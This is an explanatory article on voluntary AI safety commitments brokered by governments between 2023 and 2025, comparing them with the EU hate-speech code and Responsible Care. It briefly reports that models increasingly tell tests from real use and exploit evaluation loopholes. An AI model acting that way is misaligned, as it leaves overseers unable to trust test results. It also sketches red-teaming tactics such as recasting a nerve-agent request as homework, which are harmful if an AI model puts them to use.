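# Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Brokered by Governments, 2023 to 2025

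## What are these commitments, and when were they made?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that AI companies made, at the prompting of governments, about how they would test, secure and describe their most capable models. No law required these promises, and breaking them carries no penalty in itself. Companies made the main ones between July 2023 and February 2025, starting about eight months after the release of ChatGPT, when few countries had laws written for such models.

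The best-known commitments were made between July 2023 and May 2024. The White House announced eight commitments in July 2023. That October, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a code of conduct under its "Hiroshima process". An understanding about testing was reached in November at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul, in May 2024.

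### A single promise, up close

On 21 July 2023, seven US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to a list of voluntary commitments from the White House. The first was to test their AI systems before release and have independent experts do part of the testing, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). According to the full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, testers should check whether a model could make it easier to build or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help someone find and exploit software vulnerabilities, control physical equipment, or copy itself. They should also check for bias and discrimination.

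The commitments were voluntary in that nothing obliged the seven companies to agree, and a company that agreed but skipped the tests would face no fine under them. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, found no terms on enforcement or compliance in the commitments document. That leaves open whether an older law could apply to a broken promise. Although the commitments were voluntary, the companies wrote that they "commit" to testing, and that they intended the promises to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

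*Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (Associated Press, 2023) accurately describes the White House commitments as "brokered". In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. By July, the administration had consulted twenty other governments about the commitments. It then brought the seven companies to the White House for the announcement and published the text itself. Ten months later, the British and South Korean governments played a similar role in the Seoul commitments, which they announced they had "secured" (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*). The G7 governments instead wrote the Hiroshima code first, then called on organisations in general to follow it, without naming any.

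For the White House and Seoul commitments, a *signatory* is a company that a government has named as having agreed to them, whether or not anyone signed a document.

A company that writes its own safety policy, as OpenAI did with its Preparedness Framework in 2023, chooses the subject and wording and decides when to change it. A brokered commitment has one text for a group of rival companies and is published on a government website with their names, so outsiders can hold them all to the same wording. In practice, the two kinds overlap. At Seoul, the companies promised in a shared text that each would publish its own policy. Under that text, they can change their approaches later if they say so publicly and give reasons.

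Voluntary commitments differ more sharply from laws, which bind companies that never agreed to them and can carry penalties. One example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) list four ways a company can avoid the demands of a voluntary scheme: it can stay out, join and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that nobody can check. They also acknowledge advantages, since companies can try different methods and work to one set of promises across countries with different legal systems. Most risk management in the field is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have started turning some of the practices into legal requirements, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

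### The terms the promises use

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time, so a frontier model one year can be well behind the next. Each set of commitments sets its own threshold for which models it covers. Where the White House commitments of July 2023 mention particular models, they apply only to ones more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The promise to test therefore covered the next generation of models, not the chatbots people were already using. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) uses a wider definition that also includes models that only match the best existing ones.

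*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. For example, a tester who is refused a recipe for a nerve agent might ask again, presenting the request as homework or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces. A US executive order of October 2023 defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...", a definition that *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes. The White House promise called for testing by both a company's own staff and people from outside.

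*Pre-deployment testing* here means any evaluation, red-teaming or otherwise, that someone outside the company carries out before a model is released to the public. Under the White House promise, a company could choose its own outside experts. At Bletchley Park, governments recognised that they had a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations of frontier models took place, both before and after release, as the chair recorded in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The UK government (2023) presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their own models were safe.

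Such testing has limits that were less visible in 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release even if everyone involved keeps their testing commitments.

An *AI safety institute* is a government body that evaluates advanced models. Britain launched the first at Bletchley Park. Its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. The United States set up its own in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both changed their names in 2025, the British one to the AI Security Institute and the American one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

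*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. This is why the companies made promises about cybersecurity and "insider threats", meaning employees who might steal or leak the weights. In the White House text, the companies promised to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property".

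A *safety framework* is a company's document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A *threshold* is the point, defined in the framework, at which the company would consider a risk intolerable unless it took action to reduce it. For example, the threshold might be test results showing that a model gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, in which case the company would hold the model back until its safeguards were strong enough.

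Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own risk thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". On paper, that is the strongest promise any of them made in these years, though its effect depends greatly on where each company sets its thresholds.

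### Timeline

Governments mostly presented these commitments as interim measures. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action". In the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), the industry ministry also described its code as a bridge, in this case to a bill already before parliament. The G7, in its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, asked organisations to act "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The European Union had already passed its law when it invited companies to start applying the principles early, as described in the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact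 pledges* (2024).

- 21 July 2023: The White House announces eight commitments from seven companies.
- 12 September 2023: The White House adds Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.
- 27 September 2023: The Government of Canada launches a voluntary code for advanced generative AI.
- 30 October 2023: The leaders of the G7 (2023) welcome the Hiroshima code, which has 11 actions.
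- 2 November 2023: At Bletchley Park, ten countries, the EU and leading AI developers back joint work on testing new models, as the UK government records.
- 21 May 2024: In Seoul, 16 companies promise safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, the UK government announces.
- 26 July 2024: Apple becomes the sixteenth company to accept the White House commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).
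- 25 September 2024: The European Commission names the first signatories of the EU AI Pact, more than a hundred companies.
- 7 February 2025: The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opens a scheme for reporting on the Hiroshima code, a date given in *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.
- 7 February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI join the Seoul list, MLex (2025) reports.
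- 10 and 11 February 2025: Governments and companies meet in Paris for the summit described in the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit*, which is also the deadline for the Seoul frameworks.

Sixteen companies accepted the White House commitments and sixteen made the original Seoul commitments, but the two lists only partly overlap. Apple, Adobe and Palantir are only on the White House list. The original Seoul list included firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates.

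The OECD (2025) asked for the first reports under its scheme by 15 April 2025. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications records that responses from 19 companies were published that month. In May 2026, the OECD (2026) released a shorter version of the scheme, designed with small and medium-sized firms in mind.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

People usually ask whether the companies kept their promises, which combines four questions: what a company promised, what it then did, how much of that an outsider can verify, and whether it acted because of the promise or would have done the same anyway. These questions can have different answers even for the same company and the same promise.

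The promise to secure model weights is fairly clear. Companies would limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. Wang and colleagues searched what the 16 White House signatories had published up to the end of 2024 for evidence of such measures, but 11 of them, including Meta, Apple and Nvidia, scored zero.

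A zero means only that the search found no public document good enough to show that the company had done what it said, so the eleven zeros aren't proof of broken promises. The companies had never promised to publish their security arrangements, and they have a decent reason to keep quiet about them, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the eleven may have guarded their weights very well and others may have done nothing in particular, but we can't tell which from the public evidence.

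It is even harder to establish whether a promise caused a company's conduct, and the promise to test is a better example of this problem. OpenAI agreed to outside red-teaming in July 2023, and Wang and colleagues gave it full marks for red-teaming based on its published documents. But *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* dates the company's use of outside red-teamers to the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, a year before the White House asked for the commitment. The promise therefore cannot have started the practice. It may have widened the practice or made it awkward to drop later, but we can't tell which from a record of what the company did.

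The Seoul commitments had the same difficulty from the start. In its release, the UK government said companies would publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already", and OpenAI's vice president of global affairs pointed out in the same release that the company had adopted its own the year before. As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could report, six months after making a commitment, what they had done about each promise and whether they had changed anything because of it. The White House commitments did not include such a report.

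## Why did governments seek promises before laws, and how had earlier deals fared?

When the White House announced AI companies' voluntary commitments in July 2023, the United States had no law written for advanced AI, and the officials behind the announcement said they wanted one. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) called the commitments "a promising step" but said that managing the risks of AI would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told Axios (2023) that the government needed legislation to build its own expertise and gain authority over the companies. A law would also make the companies' new practices last.

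Congress can take years to pass a law, while a promise needs only each company's agreement. Biden's staff hurried partly because they thought government had reacted too slowly to social media, and Zients told Axios the lesson was that "we cannot chase this technology". He also expected the July text to become outdated quickly. In Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards*, he was already talking about the next round of commitments.

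The European Union had a law on the way, but it was slow. In May 2023, the EU's technology chief, Margrethe Vestager, said the AI Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which she called "obviously way too late". She wanted Europe and the United States to push the industry into a voluntary code in the meantime (Blenkinsop, *EU tech chief calls for voluntary AI code of conduct within months*). The two planned to put a joint proposal to the G7 (Inside Privacy, *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct*, 2023). When the G7 issued the Hiroshima code that October, the European Commission presented it as a complement to the binding rules that EU lawmakers were still finalising (*Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, 2023).

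In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. He also said governments should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". To hold both positions, the government had to be able to test the models itself, and he gave that job to the new AI Safety Institute. The institute had no legal backing and depended on companies for access, so the government needed their cooperation to find out what a law should say.

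The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) described voluntary measures as a way to "test and learn what works". Ministers would consider a law only if existing safeguards and legal powers were inadequate and they had found targeted measures that worked better. They would also have to doubt that every relevant company would carry out its voluntary measures effectively, and be confident that a law would not unduly dampen innovation and competition. Companies could therefore delay a law for a long time by behaving fairly well.

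In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the idea that we do not understand AI and its impact "overly bleak", given how much research had gone into explaining these systems and reducing their risks. He had a point, since the White House text had already named particular dangers to test for, including help with biological weapons. But governments had not agreed on what test result should count as a failure. The UK government wrote that its institute would not certify any system as "safe", because it wasn't clear that the available techniques could justify doing so. That is mainly an argument against laws that set a safety standard. A law could still have required companies to run tests and report the results, and the UK government noted that the United States was starting to explore compulsory reporting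 for the most powerful systems.

Governments also sought promises because national laws might not reach foreign companies. The first seven White House signatories were all American, and the UK government acknowledged that some British laws apply only to organisations based in the UK. Sunak said that AI "does not respect borders", and he invited China to Bletchley Park because he thought no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. Biden wanted a common framework with allies. A treaty or matching national laws would have taken much longer than a shared list of promises.

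### What the companies stood to gain

Companies seldom say they made a promise in order to avoid a law, so most of the evidence about their motives is indirect. It is fairly clear, though, that the White House commitments contained little that was new. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in July 2023 that the companies would be red-teaming their models before release anyway, and that the text did not specify how the models would be tested. Bloomberg Government reported that companies had to report risks such as bias but did not have to eliminate them.

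In return, the companies got to appear in public with the president as partners in making AI safe. The appearance was especially valuable to those under investigation by his administration. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) noted that some of the companies were then being investigated over alleged antitrust or privacy abuses.

The companies also got a chance to influence later rules. BSA, a trade group for business software companies, told Axios that it still wanted regulation but appreciated the White House's effort to "form some of the architecture for regulatory guardrails". A company that helps word a promise may later face a law based on what it already does. A year later, Amazon's Shannon Kellogg said the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the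 White House*.

Companies' hope of avoiding law altogether is easier to document in an earlier case, an EU code on hate speech. In January 2018, after the code had produced good results, Twitter's head of public policy said the results showed that self-regulation was "the correct path forward", according to DW's *Social media firms step up hate speech removal* (2018). Other technology companies cited the same results to argue that Germany's new hate speech law was unnecessary.

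Critics of the White House commitments had that kind of history in mind. James Steyer, who runs the non-profit Common Sense Media, said in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges to act responsibly and support strong regulation. The same day, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, called on Congress and regulators to set enforceable rules (EPIC, 2023). They worried that a signing ceremony would make the problem look dealt with, so lawmakers would turn to other issues while the companies carried on much as before.

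Supporters reply that promises can work as a rough draft of the law. Several people told Transformer that the commitments had been quicker and more flexible than legislation and had let policymakers see prototypes of policies. Lawmakers can see which promises companies manage to keep, and which are so loosely worded that almost anything satisfies them, before making any compulsory. But a draft is useful only if lawmakers turn it into law, as a few jurisdictions have begun to do. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

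### Keeping a promise to avoid a law

People who study regulation call this kind of bargain regulation "in the shadow of law". Companies regulate themselves because they expect the state to do it if they don't. In its simplest form, a company keeps its promise when:

cost of keeping it < reputational gain + (probability of a law × burden avoided)

The probability here is how much more likely a law becomes if the company breaks its promise. If a law is equally likely either way, keeping the promise doesn't help the company avoid one.

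Here is an example with invented numbers. An AI company has promised to let outsiders test its models, which costs $10 million a year but earns goodwill worth $4 million. A law would cost the company $40 million a year in paperwork and delayed releases, and its lawyers think breaking the promise would raise the chance of a law from 30% to 50%. Keeping the promise therefore avoids an expected cost of 0.2 × $40 million, or $8 million. With the goodwill, the total benefit is $12 million, which is more than the tests cost, so the company pays for them.

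Then an election brings in a government that dislikes regulation. Breaking the promise would now raise the chance of a law only from 3% to 5%, and avoiding that increase is worth $0.8 million to the company. Keeping the promise now gains the company $4.8 million in total but still costs $10 million, so it stops keeping it, even though its models are as dangerous as before and the tests cost the same. With these numbers, the company keeps its promise only if breaking it would raise the chance of a law by at least 15 percentage points, since ($10 million − $4 million) ÷ $40 million is 15%.

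| Invented case | Extra chance of a law if the company breaks its promise | Gain from keeping it | Worth the $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government is ready to legislate | 20 points | $12 million | Yes |
| The threat has faded | 2 points | $4.8 million | No |
| A law is coming whatever companies do | 0 points | $4 million | No |
| The government judges seven companies as a group | about 3 points each | about $5.2 million | No |

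The last row shows a free-rider problem. If all seven companies broke their promises, the chance of a law would go up by 20 points, but each company accounts for only about three of those points. Each would like the others to do the expensive testing. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) makes the general point that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often bears the consequences instead of the firm responsible.

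A company can also fake compliance. Suppose it spends $2 million on an impressive-looking testing policy and a few token tests. If outsiders can't tell the difference, it still gets the full $12 million benefit and comes out $10 million ahead, compared with only $2 million for an honest company.

The model leaves out executives who themselves worry about the risks. It also counts the $10 million as new spending. A company that was going to run the tests anyway has no extra cost, so it keeps its promise in every row of the table.

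### The EU's hate-speech code

The European Union tried this bargain with social media companies seven years before the White House did with AI companies. On 31 May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission on a code of conduct on illegal hate speech. Their most measurable promise was to review the majority of valid complaints within 24 hours and take down illegal posts where necessary.

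The Commission had independent evidence of how the companies performed. For six weeks that autumn, 12 organisations in nine countries reported posts that they believed broke national law and recorded what happened, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016). They made 600 reports, some as ordinary users and some through special channels for trusted organisations. The companies reviewed 40% of the reports within a day, short of the majority they had promised, and removed 28.2% of the posts.

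In response, Justice commissioner Věra Jourová warned that the companies would have to act quickly if they wanted to convince her that "the non-legislative approach can work", according to Reuters' *The EU Is Warning American Tech Giants to Crack Down on Hate* (2016). The Commission then had outside organisations repeat the exercise. The later results below come from DW, EUbusiness and the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2019 and 2022).

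| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28.2% |
| May 2017 | 51% | 59.2% |
| January 2018 | 81% | about 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The early rounds fit the shadow-of-law argument. The share of quick reviews doubled in about a year, while Jourová was threatening a law and Germany was bringing in fines of up to €50 million. But there was no comparison group of similar companies outside the code. Reuters also described the code as largely a continuation of what the companies were already doing, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

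The code also supports the critics' charge of delay. Jourová told reporters in January 2018 that the latest results made her less likely to push for legislation. She had never been keen on it, and Fortune (2018) reported that she had said she was "not in favor of hard regulation". By June 2020, when the figures were at their peak, she thought the time was "ripe" for a law. The EU's Digital Services Act, which sets rules for online platforms, entered into force in November 2022.

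The companies' performance then fell as the law got closer. That is hard to explain if any threat of law improves behaviour, but it fits the row of the invented table in which a law is coming regardless and companies no longer gain anything from good conduct. This explanation comes after the fact, and the Commission's factsheet doesn't give a cause. Even at 64.4%, the companies were still keeping their promise, which required only a majority.

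The headline figures may also overstate the companies' performance. In 2022, their removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for posts reported through the trusted channels than for posts reported by the ordinary route, up from 13.5 points a year earlier. The average therefore partly reflects treatment that ordinary users don't get. A quick review is also not necessarily correct. Facebook disagreed with the organisations about 15.5% of the posts they reported to it that year, and Jourová herself did not want companies to remove everything, because she feared this would restrict free speech.

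In January 2025, the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed a revised version of the code under the Digital Services Act. The biggest platforms that have signed it now face independent audits every year, and regulators use it as a benchmark when judging whether those platforms are meeting their legal duties to reduce risks. In the first round under the revised code, in late 2025, the platforms again reviewed most complaints within a day, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), although a change of method rules out comparison with earlier rounds. Critics and supporters of voluntary promises were both right about this code, because it helped to delay a law and later became part of one.

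The EU's code on disinformation developed in a similar way. Facebook, Google, Twitter and other companies signed it in October 2018, and at first it relied heavily on self-reporting. The signatories agreed a more detailed version in 2022. Twitter pulled out in May 2023, two months before the White House announcement, and faced no penalty under the code for leaving. Since July 2025, the code has been part of the Digital Services Act system.

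### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's case is less encouraging but better studied. The industry's US trade association set up a scheme called Responsible Care in 1989, without a government broker. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and public opinion had turned against the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

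Every member of the association had to adopt the scheme's codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but not specific results. For example, members had to reduce waste continually, but each chose its own target. They assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

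*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 paper by King and Lenox, tested whether the scheme worked. It used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the scheme took effect. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

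King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. Because large factories pollute more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others, they then estimated the emissions to expect from a facility of a given size in a given part of the industry, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size, and the main question was how much that score improved from one year to the next.

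Firms that joined were already dirtier than their peers. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. In one model, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while the members' rate rose by about two.

The finding that members did worse is shaky. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the effect of membership on a firm's relative score was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This is a weak test, because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in the early years, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Across the models, however, members did not improve faster than non-members,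 as the scheme intended them to.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at the members would have seen large companies sign a code and then pollute much less, and might well have credited the code. King and Lenox could avoid that mistake only because a law required factories to report their emissions, which gave them figures for firms that never joined.

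They argue that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike from outside, so a poor performer could borrow the reputation of the better ones. By 2002, the industry had replaced the scheme's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, citing a federal government report, that the research had directly helped the scheme achieve its promise.

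The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, from the same years, had the numerical target that Responsible Care lacked. In 1991, it asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Industry reached the second target a year early, but this was poor evidence that the programme had caused the cuts. The agency measured them from 1988, three years before it invited anyone to take part. US law was also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, to protect the ozone layer.

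### How far the comparison with AI goes

According to King, effective schemes face a credible threat from campaign groups or government, have clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and have some forum for changing the rules as the scheme grows. The hate-speech code had most of these features in its best years, while Responsible Care had very few in the 1990s. Two cases are too few to show which feature mattered most, and the hate-speech code also had the advantage that its main promise was a number.

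King and Lenox's example of success was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's safety body. It dealt with few companies, and government regulation reduced competition among them. It was also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Twice, the institute gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

AI resembles the nuclear case in that only a few companies build the most advanced models, but those companies compete fiercely. The UK government warned that "intense competition" to release more capable systems might pull companies away from the public good, and that voluntary schemes would become much harder to run if more firms began competing. In 2023, there was also no AI regulator with the power to shut anything down, and the threat behind the White House commitments was a law that Congress might not pass.

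Most of the White House promises are more like Responsible Care's codes than the 24-hour target. They commit companies to testing and to investing in security, but don't set a result to reach. The kind of check that worked on social media is also hard to copy. Anybody can report a post and time the response, but outsiders can't see which tests a company ran on an unreleased model unless the company discloses them. King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible", and in 2023 AI had no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory.

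The worst harms that governments feared from AI are also rare or have never happened. Hate speech and chemical emissions are common enough that a company's performance can be measured as a percentage. King and Lenox left major accidents out of their measure because they are too infrequent to indicate much about how well a company is run. An AI company that neglected its safety tests could likewise go years without a disaster, and to outsiders its record would look the same as a careful company's.

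## What did companies promise the White House in 2023?

The eight White House commitments take up about three pages. *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023) reports that Biden's staff and the companies worked out the text between May and July 2023, with advice from AI safety and ethics experts outside the industry. A White House fact sheet makes some of the promises sound stronger than they are in the full text.

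### The signatories

| Date | Companies | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | More powerful than any on the market |
| 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | More powerful than the company's own best |
| 26 July 2024 | Apple | White House did not specify |

Tim Fist of CNAS pointed out that the first seven companies included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build a frontier model. The September group was more mixed and included Nvidia, which designs chips, and Scale AI, which prepares training data. Wang and colleagues note that Apple joined after launching Apple Intelligence.

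Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, objected to letting the leading companies go first. He told NPR (2023) that established firms could "game" such agreements to benefit themselves while newcomers had no say. Companies that signed later got a slightly different text with the same eight promises.

### Safety: red-teaming and sharing information

The promise to red-team models is the most detailed of the eight. In the White House text of July 2023, companies committed to developing a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" testing programme, drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases of the models covered. They also promised to support research into how AI systems reach decisions and how to make them harder to misuse.

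The word "public" excludes models that a company uses only internally, and "major" is undefined. The text also doesn't set an amount of outside testing, so a company could comply by hiring either two biologists for a week or fifty specialists for three months. According to the fact sheet, testing would happen before release. The introduction to the list of commitments includes the word "before", but the numbered commitment doesn't.

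The biggest gap is what happens after the tests. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, noted that nothing explicitly connected the results to the decision to release a model. Companies did not have to brief senior staff on the results before that decision, or let outside experts test the final version rather than an earlier one that might still change. A company could therefore find that its model gave real help with a biological weapon and release it anyway without breaking its promise to red-team.

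The second commitment is to "work toward" sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The only definite step is to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The forum "can" help members share information about risks, but they don't have to share any. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 signatories had joined a suitable forum, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, but could not establish that anyone shared information about risks there.

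Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Competition law can make rival companies nervous about cooperating, even on safety, and Ee and O'Brien suggested that White House backing might ease that worry.

### Security: protecting weights and finding flaws

The third commitment, on model weights, leaves much to each company's discretion. A company need only store its weights somewhere "appropriately secure" and run an insider threat programme consistent with the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets. A company with poor protection for its trade secrets can therefore meet the commitment with equally poor protection for its weights.

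As Fist noted, companies already had a strong reason to protect models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but that didn't guarantee they could. A week before the announcement, Microsoft was dealing with a hack of US officials' emails organised by the Chinese government, in which the attackers had somehow obtained one of the company's most closely guarded keys. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser described the hack in *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a reprint of a New York Times story.

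The commitment protects only unreleased weights, so a company can still publish its weights for anyone to download, as Meta had just done with Llama 2. The fact sheet says companies should release weights only when they intend to and after considering the security risks. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this line "a gaping hole", noting that an uncensored version of one of the Llama 2 models appeared online within a day.

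Open release also affects the other promises. If a company spends months training a model to refuse requests for help with a bomb, and others can undo that work in a day, its red-teaming of the original version is much less useful. The seven companies disagreed about open release, which may be why the text doesn't address it. Ee and O'Brien also recorded arguments for open release, including that it lets more people look for safety problems.

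The fourth commitment requires companies to reward people who report flaws that testing misses. Companies can offer bounties, contests or prizes, or include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting security flaws. They don't have to fix what people report, set a minimum reward or promise not to sue researchers who probe their systems. Longpre and others, cited by Wang and colleagues, argued that fear of legal action discourages this kind of research.

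### Trust: marking, reporting, research and good works

In the fifth commitment, companies promised to help people recognise AI-made audio and images. They agreed to develop a watermark (a signal hidden in the content) or attach provenance data (a record of where the content came from). They also agreed to provide a tool for checking whether their own system made a particular item. The watermark or provenance data has to identify the service or model but not the user.

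The watermarking commitment doesn't cover text, although the fact sheet refers to AI-generated "content" in general. Caleb Withers of CNAS called this a missed opportunity, since the most powerful systems of the time mostly produced text. He acknowledged that people can often defeat a watermark by paraphrasing text or editing an image. The commitment exempts content that people can easily tell from reality, as well as the default voices of AI assistants. It applies only to systems introduced after a company has developed its watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one.

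The sixth commitment, public reporting, gives outsiders the most to check. For each significant public release of a covered model, a company must publish a report on its safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Biden said at the announcement that companies would make the results of their risk assessments public. But companies may leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible, and each company decides when that is. The exception is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helped design a toxin could itself be dangerous, but a company can also use it to hide an embarrassing result.

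Some companies were already publishing part of this information and withholding the rest, citing safety and competition. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, reported doubts that the promise would make companies publish more than they wanted to.

The seventh commitment, on societal risks, is much vaguer. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Wang and colleagues point out that protecting children could mean stopping a model from producing sexual images of them, or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. A company that did either could claim to have kept that promise.

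In the last commitment, the companies promised to support frontier AI that helps with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyberattacks, to support training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology. This does little to restrain the companies, because they already wanted to build frontier systems and only promised that some would help with such problems.

### Which models the promises covered

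The commitments on red-teaming, protecting model weights, bounties for finding flaws, marking AI-generated content and public reporting apply only to models "within scope". The other three have no such limit, but they are vaguer.

The July commitments covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

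In an invented example set in October 2023, a company's best model scores 50 on some overall measure of ability, while GPT-4, the best on the market, scores 80. The company then trains a new model that scores 65.

The September wording covers the new model, because its score of 65 is above 50. The company therefore has to red-team it with outside experts, guard its weights until release, offer bounties for finding flaws and publish a report. The July wording doesn't cover the model, because 65 is below 80, so the company could release it without doing any of this. Both wordings would cover a model scoring 85, and neither would cover a small, cheap model scoring 45.

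Amazon was in roughly this position in July. If it had released a model better than its own Titan but weaker than GPT-4, its promise to test models would not have applied. The two wordings have the same effect for whichever company has the best model on the market.

The White House gave no reason for the change. A likely one is that few of the eight new companies were about to surpass GPT-4, so the July wording would have committed them to very little. One argument for the narrower July scope is that a model no better than GPT-4 adds little danger when GPT-4 is already available, provided its safeguards are equally good. But under that scope, nobody would have promised to check those safeguards.

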